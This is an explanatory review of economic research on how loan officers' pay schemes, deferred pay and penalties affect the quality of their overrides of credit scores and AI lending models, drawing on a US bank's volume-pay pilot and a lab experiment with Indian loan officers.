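# How Loan Officers' Pay, Rotation and Accountability Affect the Quality of Their Credit Overrides

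## How a loan officer's override works and what pay does to it

A loan officer at a bank or other lender receives applications for credit, investigates them and decides, alone or with colleagues, whether to lend. Many lenders also use a computer to recommend whether to approve a loan or on what terms, through a credit score, risk rating or machine-learning model. An override is an officer's decision to depart from that recommendation. Lenders allow overrides because no formula captures everything that matters about a borrower. They also worry about overrides because officers have their own interests, which depend on how the lender pays them, how long they keep the same borrowers and what happens to them when a loan goes bad.

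Economists have studied these questions using bank records from several countries and a few experiments. In most of the studies, officers had discretion around a score or a set of guidelines. In a smaller number, they overruled a machine-learning model. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

A low-side override approves an applicant with a failing score, and a high-side override refuses an applicant with a passing one. The compliance company Asurity also applies these labels to loan terms. Its *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) counts any treatment more favourable than the algorithm's as low-side, which would include a lower interest rate.

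### One application, from form to repayment

Suppose the owner of a small printing shop asks for a loan. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes the steps one of the largest US commercial banks took to handle such requests in the mid-2000s.

The business owner fills in a form with the amount, purpose and collateral, and attaches accounts, tax papers and a list of assets. The branch's loan officer verifies these, pulls the credit ratings of the owner and the business from an outside agency, and gets a value for the collateral. The officer then interviews the owner at length about why they want the money and how the business is likely to do. The officer uses all this to settle on an internal rating, which is the bank's own risk grade for the borrower. The computer combines the rating with the loan size and the firm's debts and returns broad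 guidelines for the terms.

If the shop falls short of the bank's credit-score requirements but the officer still thinks it deserves the loan, she can override the result by adjusting its internal score. She must justify any departure from the bank's usual practice, and risk-management staff closely monitor local overrides. A committee of the branch manager and the branch's loan officers (often there is only one) then decides, and the officer writes the offer letter. In 2004 the bank approved 43 of every 100 applications, but 12 of those applicants withdrew, leaving 31 loans.

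From then on the officer has little to do with the loan. The risk-management department monitors it, and the officer meets the owner again on the loan's anniversary to discuss the business and any further borrowing. If the shop stops paying in year three of a five-year loan, at least two years have passed since the decision to lend.

The officer at this bank supplied part of the computer's input herself, so Agarwal and Ben-David observed discretion around a guideline. Other lenders separate the computer's assessment from the officer's judgment more fully. In its handbook *Retail Lending*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, lists four results that an automated system for consumer loans can return: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Staff generally see only the last two. At the Chinese lender whose officers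 overrule an AI model, the model finishes its report before the officer meets the applicant.

### What the officer knows and what the officer wants

The case for letting loan officers override a credit score depends on the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information is facts that someone else can record and check, such as repayment history or income. Soft information is the officer's impression of the borrower and the business, which a third party cannot easily verify. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, use a borrower's character as an example. A lender can produce records that the borrower paid bills on time, but nobody can fully document that the borrower is honest. Rating honesty as 3 on a form doesn't make it hard information unless one officer's 3 means the same as another's. Liberti and Petersen treat hard and soft information as ends of a continuum, and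 they note that the person who gathers soft information usually has to be the person who uses it.

A good reason to override is that the officer has learned something the score leaves out. For example, a printing shop may have lost money last year because a machine broke, and the officer has seen the new one running.

The bad reason for an override is that the officer gains from changing the decision. She gets a bonus for the loan, or she is behind on a target, or the owner is a friend. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to act against an employer's interest when the employer cannot see or verify the action. It is hard to eliminate here because the file looks the same whether the reason is good or bad. It shows a low score, an approval and a paragraph about a new machine, and the bank has no independent way to check what the officer thought of the owner.

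Officers can also be wrong because of gut feeling or overconfidence, with nothing to gain from the override. A high number of overrides may have none of these causes. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats it as a sign that the scoring system doesn't fit the lender's own credit policy, and adds that inconsistent overrides can amount to unlawful discrimination.

An experiment with suppliers who sell on credit gives some idea of how these motives mix. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that uses a neural network to score business customers and recommend a credit line for each. They gave a random half of 428 lenders an on-screen slider for moving the recommended line up or down. The slider allowed a true override of a machine-learning model, though the lenders were suppliers giving customers time to pay, and the data end three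 months after the slider appeared. Lenders with the slider moved furthest from the recommendation for very opaque customers and for customers that several suppliers were competing for.

Credit risk improved, relative to lenders without the slider, only among private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence, where one would expect a supplier to have information the model lacked. Among the contested customers, credit risk got worse while later sales orders rose. Costello and colleagues could not see what incentives each lender's staff faced, so sales staff may have pushed these decisions through, or the lenders may have sensibly accepted more risk in return for more business.

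A lender that distrusts its officers' motives could ignore soft information and lend on the score alone. Heider and Inderst (2012), in *Loan Prospecting*, use a theoretical model to show why a bank might do this. Officers in the model must find customers and honestly report what they learn about them. When competition makes finding customers more important, the bank may choose to ignore soft information and turn its officers into salespeople on steep volume pay, which rises with the number or value of loans made, whether or not borrowers repay.

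Officers paid by volume still have a motive to get loans approved when they can't override decisions. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a lender that decided on hard information alone and paid its officers by volume. Officers would re-enter an application until it cleared the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts defaulted more often. A report on overrides would have shown nothing unusual, because the officers weren't overriding any decisions.

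### The officer's sums

A small model makes the effect of pay easier to see. Let p be the chance that the applicant defaults. The lender pays the officer G if she approves and the borrower repays, B if she approves and the borrower defaults, and R if she refuses. An officer who cares only about her average pay approves when

(1 − p)G + pB ≥ R,

which, as long as G is larger than B, is the same as

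p ≤ (G − R)/(G − B).

The fraction on the right is her cut-off, the highest default risk she will accept.

As an invented example, let G = 30, B = −120 and R = 0, which puts the officer's cut-off at 30/150, or 20%. If the bank earns 8 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, the same formula puts its cut-off at 8/68, just under 12%. An applicant with a 15% chance of default is then worth 7.5 to the officer on average and costs the bank 2.2. If the bank uses the score to reject everyone above 12%, the officer has a reason to make low-side overrides for applicants up to 20%, even when she has no private knowledge about them.

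Pay can also make the officer too cautious. If the penalty for a default rises to 570, her cut-off falls to a 5% chance of default. She will then make high-side overrides, rejecting applicants with an 8% chance of default on whom the bank would have made money.

The reasoning so far takes p as given, but much of an officer's job is to find out more about the borrower. Suppose an afternoon of phone calls would reveal for certain whether a borrower will default. If the officer would otherwise approve the loan, the calls change her pay only if they show that the borrower will default, which happens with probability p. She then refuses the loan and gets R instead of B. The calls are therefore worth p(R − B) to her, and she makes them if she values the afternoon at less than that.

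Here is what different pay schemes do, again with invented figures, for an applicant whose default risk is 10%:

| Pay scheme | G | B | R | Officer approves up to | Worth of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus and penalty | 30 | −120 | 0 | 20% | 12 |
| Volume pay | 30 | 30 | 0 | everyone | 0 |
| Bonus for repaid loans, no penalty | 30 | 0 | 0 | everyone | 0 |
| Bonus and heavier penalty | 30 | −220 | 0 | 12% | 22 |
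| Bonus, penalty and a fee for refusals | 30 | −120 | 12 | 12% | 13.2 |

Under volume pay, p(R − B) is −3, because acting on bad news would cost the officer her bonus. She would ignore the news, so the check is worth nothing to her and she has no reason to make it. Her overrides then carry no information, however good she is at judging borrowers. Paying the bonus only on repaid loans changes nothing in this model, because a default still costs her no more than a refusal.

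Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) build a fuller version of this model in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, for their experiment with Indian loan officers. In their version, a check catches only some of the bad borrowers. The condition for checking has the same form: the chance that the check exposes a bad borrower, times the gap between the refusal payment and the default payment, must exceed the cost of the effort. Checking must also be worth more to the officer than refusing every application unread, which is the problem with the last row of the table. For an applicant at 40% risk, whom the officer would otherwise turn down, a perfect check is worth (1 − p)(G − R), which is 18 without the refusal fee and 10.8 with it. The fee prevents reckless approvals but also weakens the officer's incentive to look for good borrowers with bad scores.

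Giving the officer the bank's own stakes, 8 and −60, would make her cut-off match the bank's exactly. Cole and colleagues note that this contract gives her the whole margin on the loan and makes her cover the whole loss. No bank can enforce that on an employee's salary. Economists call this limit on what she can lose limited liability. When no payment can fall below zero and defaults are rare, there are cases in which no contract will get the officer to check at all.

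Delay also weakens the penalty, because the officer may have changed branch or employer by the time the loan fails. If she has only a 50% chance of facing the penalty of 120, the expected penalty is 60 and her cut-off rises from 20% to 33%. How long officers keep their borrowers therefore matters even when the pay scheme doesn't change.

G, B and R can include more than money. Officers have career concerns, meaning they want to look competent to the people who decide their future, so a failed loan hurts them in ways their contract doesn't specify. Cole and colleagues found that officers on pure volume pay still turned some applicants down, which they interpret as a sign of career concerns. These concerns can also discourage good overrides. If a default looks worse on an officer's record when she went against the score, her B is lower for low-side overrides than for loans the score supported,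 and she may follow the score even when she has good reason not to.

### Telling a good override from a bad one

Overrides are good if the lender does better on the cases where the officer departs from the recommendation than it would have done by following it. This is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened if the officer had followed the recommendation. Researchers have approached this problem in three ways.

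The most direct way to judge an override is to look at later defaults or late payments. Costello and colleagues did this with a control group, which gives about the most reliable comparison available. Without one, the analyst has to find comparable loans where the officer followed the score. Defaults also don't measure what the lender earned. Judged by payment risk alone, the suppliers' overrides on contested customers were a mistake, but counting the extra sales might change that conclusion.

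High-side overrides are even harder to judge, because a refused applicant never gets the loan and so has no repayment record to show whether the refusal was right. The lender can count the bad loans its officers approved, but it can't tell how many good loans they refused.

Where the lender has the data, profit is a better measure of an override than defaults. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, take the profit on each loan as the officer made it and subtract an estimate of the profit under the AI model's proposed terms. An override can look bad judged by defaults but good by this measure. Suppose the model proposes lending 100, the officer cuts it to 60, and the borrower repays nothing. The loan defaulted, but the override saved the lender 40. The estimate may be wrong, because a borrower might have behaved differently with a larger loan or a lower rate.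 Calculating the profit on the actual loan also requires assumptions. In the later journal version of their paper, Cole and colleagues discount repayments at 8% and assume that the lender recovers a tenth of a defaulted loan.

The last way is to test whether the officer's own ratings predict default better than the score does. If they do, the officer is adding something. This measures judgement before a committee or lending limit affects the decision, and it requires no guess about what would have happened otherwise. But it can miss inflated ratings. Cole and colleagues had officers rate each file on 15 criteria. The ratings predicted default strongly under every pay scheme, yet officers on volume pay inflated them by as much as 0.3 standard deviations, for good and bad loans alike. This inflation leaves the ranking of borrowers intact, so the ratings can still predict default well. It also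 lets more applicants clear any fixed threshold, and the resulting loans may look safer on paper than comparable loans that stricter officers approved.

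## A US bank that paid loan officers by volume

The US bank that Agarwal and Ben-David studied had paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary for many years. By 2004 other lenders in New England had started paying for performance, and the managers of the bank's division there decided to try it too. In January 2005 they moved about half of the division's loan officers to volume pay and left the rest on salary. The officers had discretion around a guideline, not a machine-learning model. The data cover approvals, loan sizes and officers' ratings, but not which decisions were overrides.

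### How the pilot worked

Officers in the pilot got 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. The bank scored each officer's performance, giving half the weight to the dollars she lent, a quarter to the number of loans and a quarter to how quickly she reached decisions. The first version of the study, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), gives the payment scale. An officer who reached 80% of her previous year's monthly performance got $333 for the month. Matching the previous year earned her $540, and beating it by 20% earned her $790. Each percentage point in between added $10 to $15.

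The average officer in the pilot group earned about $43,000 in 2004, so a 20% cut cost her about $717 a month. On this scale she had to beat her previous year by about 14% to earn that back.

The bank also reviewed loans after approval, and an officer lost her bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of her approvals unsatisfactory. Officers faced no formal penalty when a loan defaulted, although making bad loans repeatedly could damage their careers.

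The bank had grown through mergers, the latest in 2001, and still ran two personnel systems. The managers put the new pay into the acquiring bank's system because that was easiest, so the officers who received it weren't chosen at random. Officers couldn't switch systems. Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups' applications and loans from 2004 and found no significant differences in size, collateral, credit scores, officers' ratings or interest rates.

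They had more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005, handled by more than 130 officers. Their basic figures are:

| | Salaried group, 2004 | Salaried group, 2005 | Pilot group, 2004 | Pilot group, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,920 | 7,564 | 7,996 | 7,788 |
| Approval rate | 44.9% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 59.2% |
| Loans made | 2,192 | 2,744 | 2,548 | 3,680 |
| Average loan | $224,614 | $253,219 | $216,048 | $301,004 |
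| Loans larger than the borrower requested | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| Loans 90 days late within a year | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Approval rates rose by 6.3 percentage points among salaried officers and by 15.6 points in the pilot group. If the pilot group's rate would also have risen by 6.3 points on its old pay, as a difference-in-differences design assumes, the pilot raised it by the other 9.3 points. Agarwal and Ben-David estimate the effect at about 8 points, using regressions that make the same comparison but adjust for the month, the borrower's industry and each officer's usual behaviour.

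### More loans from the same applicants

In the regression estimates, the pilot led officers to make 31% more loans and to make them 15% larger. Decisions, which took roughly 40 days, came about three days faster. The share of loans that defaulted, meaning they were at least 90 days late within a year, rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the salaried group's 2005 rate. The study's abstract gives 24%, which matches a simple comparison of 5.2% with 4.2%. Interest rates didn't rise, so the bank earned nothing extra for the added risk.

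The managers had wanted officers to find new business, but the officers didn't. Applications rose by 0.7% and the average amount requested by less than 2%, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Applicants' quality didn't improve either. (The abstract of Agarwal and Ben-David's published article says that treated officers attracted new applications, which contradicts these results and is probably a mistake.) Officers approved more of the people who were already applying and lent them more. On paper, the approved borrowers looked the same as the salaried officers' borrowers, with similar credit scores and predicted default rates.

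The 31% looks too high to me if it is taken as growth in the bank's total lending.

In the table's totals, loans rose 44% in the pilot group and 25% in the salaried group, so only about a 15% increase can be attributed to the pilot. The regression gives every officer's month equal weight, so large percentage rises among officers who made few loans may account for some of the gap between its estimate and this 15%.

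The default result depends on a small number of loans. Of the 192 pilot loans that defaulted, an estimated 44 or so did so because of the new scheme. If the two groups' 2005 loans had been equally risky, a gap as wide as the one between their default rates, 5.2% and 4.3%, would still occur about one time in ten. The regression estimate is more precise because it also compares officers' lending with their own past lending, but it covers only the first year of five-year loans, in a good period for the economy.

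### What officers did with bad news

Soft information can't be observed directly, so Agarwal and Ben-David inferred its role. Loans approved under the pilot looked the same on paper but defaulted more often, so something that wasn't on paper must have changed. The weight of outside credit scores in approval decisions also nearly doubled, while the weight of officers' own ratings of borrowers fell by two thirds. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers approved applicants who looked good on paper and ignored unfavourable soft information.

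The fall in the weight on ratings is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. The 2014 version of the study found the opposite with the same loans. There, Agarwal and Ben-David isolated the part of each officer's rating that the recorded facts couldn't explain, and found that its weight in approvals nearly doubled, though it predicted default no better than before. Ratings also became more favourable, especially for borderline applicants, where the officer's opinion mattered most.

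These results imply different things about overrides. In the 2014 version, officers pushed harder for loans without evidence to support their opinions. In the revised version, they relied on the credit scores and didn't use what they knew. Officers leaving bad news out of their ratings could explain both results, but the data can't show whether it does. In both versions, officers did a worse job of keeping out borrowers who would default, as the model in the previous section predicts for volume pay.

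The best evidence that pay drove these decisions is their timing within the month. The bonus count restarted every month, so an extra loan was usually worth more to an officer late in the month. In the 2014 version, pilot officers were 2.7 percentage points more likely to approve a loan in the second half of the month, and those loans were 0.3 points more likely to default. Salaried officers showed no such pattern.

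Longer-serving officers in the pilot also approved more loans than newer colleagues, which Agarwal and Ben-David attribute to weaker career concerns. This evidence is less convincing, because the 2.5-point gap in approval rates shrinks to half a point once the regression also controls for the officer's gender.

### Why the credit model missed the extra defaults

Agarwal and Ben-David used the 2004 loans to build a model, separate from the bank's scoring system, that predicts default from credit scores, collateral and the size of the loan requested. It predicted defaults well for the loans that salaried officers made in 2005, but its predictions for the pilot group's loans had no detectable relation to which borrowers defaulted.

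One reason is that officers had already used their judgement to screen the 2004 loans. Suppose 100 applicants have the same passing score, and 10 of them have a problem that only shows up in an interview. Half of those 10 would default, compared with 4% of the others. If officers turn down eight of the 10, the bank lends to 92 people and about 5% default. If officers stop acting on what they hear, the bank lends to all 100 and 8.6% default. The same score then goes with a much higher risk.

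The other reason is loan size. The model failed mainly on loans that were larger than the borrower had requested or unusually large for that kind of borrower. On the remaining loans, it did about as well for the pilot group as for the salaried group. Agarwal and Ben-David argue that the model was unreliable outside the narrower range of loan sizes it had learned from.

The model may also have missed the danger simply because it used the amount the borrower requested, which was smaller than the loan the bank made. The 2014 version of the study used the final loan terms, and its predictions reflected some of the danger. More than 10% of the pilot group's loans had a predicted default risk of 15% to 30%, while the salaried group's loans stayed below 15%.

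A lender that relies on a score to catch bad overrides should therefore be careful after changing how it pays officers, because the average score of approved loans can stay the same while the loans get worse. Scoring each loan's final terms would help catch oversized loans, but not bad news that officers leave out. This bank found the problem when its risk-management division, which monitored the pilot every month, reported at the beginning of 2006 that defaults were higher than expected. The managers put everyone back on a fixed salary and cancelled the planned expansion.

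### An earlier paper on the same pilot

An earlier study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Perverse Incentives at the Banks?* (Agarwal and Wang, 2009), reports larger estimates. Incentive pay raised the approval rate by 47%, the number of loans by 44%, the average loan size by 45% and the default rate by 24%.

Both papers study the same pilot. The new pay began in January 2005 and ended in early 2006 in both, and the numbers of applications, loans and defaults match exactly. The bonuses also match, since the annual awards of $4,000, $6,500 and $9,500 in Agarwal and Wang are about 12 times the monthly amounts in the other paper. Agarwal and Wang's estimates are larger because they compare the pilot group with itself a year earlier, without subtracting the growth in the salaried group.

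Agarwal and Wang also describe the bonus differently. They say half the weight was on "pull-through yield", the share of applications that an officer turned into loans, with a target of 48%. Agarwal and Ben-David don't explain the discrepancy. If Agarwal and Wang are right, the bonus would help explain why officers didn't look for new customers. Approving more of the existing applicants raises the yield, while bringing in a weak applicant and refusing them lowers it. The pilot group's yield rose from 32% to 47%, just short of the target.

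Agarwal and Wang's results on soft information are closer to the 2014 version than to the revised one. They sorted loan applications by how much of the officer's rating the recorded facts couldn't explain, which they treat as a measure of soft information. In 2004, pilot officers approved applications in the top fifth 1.24 times as often as those in the bottom fifth, and the resulting loans defaulted 1.19 times as often. In 2005, the approval ratio was 2.36 and the default ratio was 3.05. The salaried group's ratios barely changed.

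They estimate that the pilot cost the bank $6.9 million. They count fees of 2% on about $600 million of extra lending, then subtract the higher wages and half the value of the extra defaulted loans. They leave out interest. A profit margin of 1.2% on the extra lending for one year would cancel the loss, though defaults after the first year would increase it. They also attribute all of the pilot group's growth to the new pay.

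The 2014 version of the Agarwal and Ben-David study is more cautious and couldn't rule out that the pilot was profitable overall, because the bank's cost of funds was unknown. But it found that the riskiest loans lost money. Borrowers with a predicted default risk of 25% to 30% paid interest of about 10.5%, only 2.2 points more than the safest borrowers. Covering the risk would have taken a margin of at least 12 to 21 points.

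### How far the pay was responsible

The comparison covers only two personnel systems, so any other difference between the acquiring and acquired banks' officers could affect it. For example, the acquiring bank's branches might have responded differently to the credit boom of 2005. But approvals jumped as soon as the pilot began and stayed high all year, which counts against such explanations.

The bank announced the pilot around June 2004, so officers also had time and reason to delay loans until January, when they would earn a bonus on them. Weak results in 2004 would make their targets easier to meet, because the bank compared each officer's performance with the previous year's. Agarwal and Wang looked for signs that officers had held loans back and found none.

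The monthly figures leave some doubt about whether officers held loans back in the autumn. The pilot group turned 35% of applications into loans from January to August 2004 but only 25% from September to December, while the salaried group stayed at 31% to 32%. Over the whole second half of the year, however, both groups were at about 30%. Any loans held back would also have run out within a few months, but the effect lasted through 2005.

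A bigger limitation is that several things changed at once. Officers got a new job description along with the new pay, because managers wanted them to look for customers. They may also have read the change as an instruction to lend more, as Agarwal and Ben-David acknowledge in the 2014 version. A quarter of the bonus rewarded speed, which alone gave officers a reason to investigate less. The end-of-month pattern is hard to explain without the bonus, but the pilot can't show how much each change contributed to the overall effect. Cole and colleagues' experiment in India varied officers' pay while keeping their task the same.

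The 5% quality test didn't prevent the rise in defaults. No version of the study reports how many officers failed it, so it is unclear whether anyone lost a bonus because of it. An obvious weakness was that reviewers judged the underwriting after approval, and a file with good credit scores and a favourable rating would look satisfactory even if the officer had left out something worrying from the interview. The test may even have encouraged officers to favour applicants who looked good on paper, since those approvals were the easiest to defend.

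### Why a bank might choose volume pay anyway

In Heider and Inderst's theory, competition pushes a bank towards volume pay because it becomes too expensive to pay officers both for finding customers and for reporting bad news honestly.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows the problem. Suppose an officer would need 9 in extra pay to make up for the effort of a month's search, and she finds an applicant half the time. One applicant in ten has a problem that only she can see, and half of those applicants default. As before, the bank pays her G for a loan that the borrower repays and nothing for a default. It pays her R whenever she makes no loan, because it can't tell whether she refused an applicant or never looked for one.

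To get her to refuse a bad applicant, the bank must make R at least half of G, since approving the loan would earn her G half the time. But she also gets R if she stays at her desk, and searching finds a good applicant in 45% of months, so G must exceed R by 20 to make her search. The lowest pay that meets both conditions is G = 40 and R = 20, which averages 29 a month.

If the bank instead ignores what she knows and pays 18 for every loan, she will still search, and her pay averages 9. Honest reporting therefore costs the bank 20 more a month, but it prevents one bad loan every 20 months. If lending to a bad applicant costs the bank 600 on average, that saves 30 a month, so honest reporting is worth paying for.

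Now suppose rivals take half the customers, and she finds an applicant in only a quarter of months. Honest reporting requires G = 80 and R = 40, and her pay averages 49. Volume pay still averages 9. Honest reporting now costs the bank 40 a month more than volume pay and saves it only 15, so the bank does better to pay by volume and accept the bad loans.

The pilot partly fits this theory. The managers introduced volume pay because of competition, and lending rose while quality fell. But in Heider and Inderst's theory the bank knowingly lowers its standards, whereas these managers kept the same approval process and dropped the scheme when they saw the defaults. The pilot is better evidence of how officers respond to volume pay than of why banks offer it.

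Inderst (2008) argues in *Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending* that credit scoring lets a lender give officers strong incentives without harming the quality of its decisions. The pilot doesn't test this directly, because its officers still had a say in who got a loan, but it suggests that a score built from salaried officers' loans may stop working when the officers' pay changes. Even removing officers' discretion may not be enough to protect the quality of decisions, since officers in Berg, Puri and Rocholl's study re-entered applications.

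## An experiment with loan officers' contracts in India

In the US pilot, other things changed along with pay. To isolate the effect of pay, Cole and colleagues brought 206 loan officers from several Indian commercial banks into a computer lab and changed only the contract. The median officer was 35, worked for a public-sector bank and had ten years' experience. The officers made 14,675 decisions on real loan applications that a large Indian lender had already processed.

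The officers saw no credit score or computer recommendation, so they had nothing to override. But the experiment measured how pay affects an officer's own judgement of a file, and lenders rely on that judgement when they allow overrides.

### How a session worked

The applications were for unsecured loans to small businesses that had not borrowed from the lender before. The median loan was $6,383 over three years. The lender supplied at least nine months of repayment records, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted, meaning fallen at least 60 days behind. They could therefore pay an officer for the outcome of a loan on the day she approved it, which no bank can do.

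In an hour-long session, an officer judged six files: four loans in good standing, one loan that had defaulted, and one application the lender had refused. The researchers chose this mix because officers in a pilot survey said it was what they saw at work, but they didn't tell the participants what it was. The officer could open sections of each file on screen, such as the accounts, reports of visits to the business and the owner's home, and any credit report. She rated the applicant on 15 criteria and then approved or refused the loan.

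The researchers drew a contract at random for each session and quizzed the officer to check that she understood it. The three main contracts paid these amounts, in rupees per file:

| Contract | Repaid loan (G) | Default (B) | Refusal (R) | Cut-off | Pay for approving all six files | Pay for judging all six correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-powered | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 80 | 100 |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 33% | 0 | 200 |
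| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 | everyone | 120 | 80 |

The cut-offs come from the formula in the first section, (G − R)/(G − B). The totals count an application that the lender had refused as a default, as the researchers did when they paid officers. An officer on high-powered pay who approved every file would earn four bonuses of Rs 50 and lose all Rs 200 on the two bad files. An officer on volume pay earned Rs 40 less for judging every file correctly than for approving them all. Officers also got a fixed Rs 100 for turning up. Their usual wage was about Rs 125 an hour, so the amounts at stake were not trivial.

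The contracts also differed in how much they rewarded officers for reading the file. If an applicant has a one-in-three chance of being bad, a check that always tells good applicants from bad ones earns an officer on high-powered pay about Rs 33 more on average. It earns an officer on low-powered pay about Rs 3 more, and an officer on volume pay nothing more.

Even the high-powered cut-off was probably too loose for the lender. In their 2011 draft, Cole and colleagues estimated that if the lender charged 12% interest, it would profit most by refusing applicants with a default risk above 10% to 12%. The journal version puts the lender's margin at around 30%. At that margin, and if the lender recovers a tenth of a defaulted loan, as they assume, it breaks even at a default risk of roughly 25%.

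### What the contracts changed

These are the plain averages for officers who got their pay straight away:

| | Low-powered | High-powered | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Good loans approved | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Bad loans refused | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Lender's refusals also refused | 51% | 48% | 29% |
| Profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |
| Profit per file judged | $530 | $576 | $555 |

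After adjusting for differences between sessions, officers and files, Cole and colleagues estimate that volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with low-powered pay. The rise was similar for every kind of file: 7 to 9 points for good loans, 5 to 8 for bad loans and about 10 for applications the lender had refused. Officers on volume pay were applying looser standards to all applicants, not finding good borrowers they would otherwise have missed.

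Officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve bad loans under high-powered pay than under low-powered pay, while their approvals of good loans hardly changed. The effect on bad loans shrinks to 6 points, which could be due to chance, when the regression controls for differences between officers and between loan files.

Officers made the right decision on about 64% of files whichever contract they had. Approving every file would have been right 67% of the time, because four of the six were good. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of an officer's performance because a default costs the lender much more than a good loan earns.

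Profit is a better guide, but the figures in the paper's introduction are larger than its tables support. According to the introduction, high-powered pay raised profit per approved loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan. The main estimates are $149 and $176, or 2.3% and 2.8%. The introduction also puts the loss from volume pay at up to 5% of the median loan, but the main comparison shows no loss. In sessions where officers had to pay to see parts of the file, the loss was $166, or 2.6%.

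The 5% seems to come from a different contract, which the 2011 draft by Cole and colleagues describes in full. It paid officers Rs 100 for each loan that was repaid and nothing for a default or a refusal. This contract did more damage than volume pay, even though officers earned nothing from bad loans. Approvals rose by 13 to 16 points, about twice as much as under volume pay, and profit fell by $270 to $300 per approved loan. A likely reason is that the bonus was five times as large as under volume pay.

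Volume pay did not clearly reduce the lender's profit per file judged, because most of the extra loans were good. On these figures, a lender with plenty of capital and few applicants might be happy with it. But the figures exclude applications the lender had refused, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Officers on volume pay approved 71% of these applications, compared with 49% for officers on low-powered pay, so volume pay may cost the lender more than the figures show.

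### How hard officers looked

The researchers measured effort by counting the sections of each file that an officer opened. In about half of the sessions, they also gave the officer Rs 108 to spend, charged Rs 3 for each section beyond the basic ones, and let the officer keep whatever was left.

High-powered pay led officers to open about 0.4 more sections per file when reading was free, from an average of about five. When they had to pay to read, they spent an extra Rs 0.8 to Rs 1.2 per file. (The journal version's text describes this as 0.8 to 1.2 more sections, but one of its tables reports the same figures as money spent and an increase of 0.25 to 0.35 sections, which fits the price.) The increase in reading was small, about 6% to 9%. Officers differed much more from each other. An officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th.

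Volume pay had no detectable effect on the number of sections of the file that officers opened, although the model predicts that they would stop reading altogether. They still approved a larger share of applicants. Something similar may have happened in the US pilot, where officers seem to have ignored bad news.

The 2011 draft also includes the experiment's closest test of override quality. Cole and colleagues built a credit-scoring model from the lender's loans and compared its predictions with decisions the officers had made without seeing it. An officer scored 1 on a file if she disagreed with the model and was right, −1 if she disagreed and was wrong, and 0 if she agreed. When officers had to pay for information, those on high-powered pay scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher than those on low-powered pay. The difference was statistically significant at only some of the risk levels used as the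 model's cutoff for refusing a loan.

Officers penalized for defaults beat the model on a net 7 to 10 more files out of every 100. The gap falls to 5, and could be due to chance, when the regression compares each officer's results under different contracts. This is weak evidence that a penalty for defaults makes officers' disagreements with a model more useful, and the journal version leaves open whether officers can outperform a credit score at all.

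### Paying officers later

In some sessions, Cole and colleagues delayed all of an officer's contract pay by three months. This is a mild form of deferred pay, which lenders withhold until they know how a loan has turned out.

The delay cancelled the extra effort that high-powered pay had produced. Officers on immediate high-powered pay spent Rs 1.2 more per file on information than officers on immediate low-powered pay, while those on delayed high-powered pay spent Rs 0.5 less than the same low-powered group. The difference between immediate and delayed high-powered pay is very unlikely to be chance. The delay also reduced the number of sections officers opened by 0.24 to 0.61 out of about four, close to the 5% to 14% drop in effort that the paper's introduction reports. Loans looked less profitable with the delay, but that difference could be chance.

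This is a surprisingly strong reaction to a three-month wait. The researchers delayed all three payments equally, so the officer's cut-off didn't change and only the value of checking fell. If she values money in three months at 10% less, a check worth Rs 33 is now worth Rs 30, still ten times the price of a section, so ordinary impatience can't account for the drop. Cole and colleagues mention that officers may be short of cash or may worry about leaving their employer before the money arrives. In a lab, some may also have doubted that the researchers would pay, or thought it too much trouble to come back for the money.

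More than 90% of the defaults in this sample came within the first five months, so a bank that wanted to penalise most of them would have to wait longer than the experiment did. Immediate high-powered pay, which worked best, was possible only because the loans were old. Banks also tend to pay bonuses early and apply penalties late, which discourages effort and loosens the officer's cut-off for approving loans. The experiment didn't test that combination.

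Delaying volume pay may have improved the loans that officers approved. Loans approved under immediate volume pay earned $166 less than those under the low-powered baseline, while loans approved under delayed volume pay earned $55 less. The difference between the two is borderline, since a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A likely explanation is that a distant bonus tempts officers less, so their professional habits count for more.

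### Letting officers lose money

High-powered pay deducted Rs 100 for each default, but an officer whose total for the session was negative got nothing. Like any bank employee, she therefore had limited liability. An officer who suspected that she had already approved two bad loans had little to lose by approving a third.

To remove this protection, the researchers gave some officers Rs 200 at the start of the session, to take home unless penalties used it up. An officer with the worst possible session, approving both bad files and refusing all four good ones, lost exactly Rs 200.

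Officers with money to lose seemed to work harder and be more cautious. They spent Rs 1.9 more per file on information than the low-powered group, while officers on ordinary high-powered pay spent Rs 1.2 more. Their approval rate was also about 3 points lower than that of officers on ordinary high-powered pay. Neither difference is statistically significant in the journal version, although the 2011 draft found clearer gains in the time officers spent on each file. Profit did not clearly improve. Compared with ordinary high-powered pay, it was $10 higher per approved loan but $56 lower per file judged, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

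So penalties achieved most of their possible effect even with limited liability in place. This may not hold for larger sums. Officers had received the Rs 200 as a gift minutes earlier, and people may give up a gift more easily than a month's salary. Officers can also lose their jobs at a real bank, a risk that no lab can reproduce.

### Ratings that rise with the bonus

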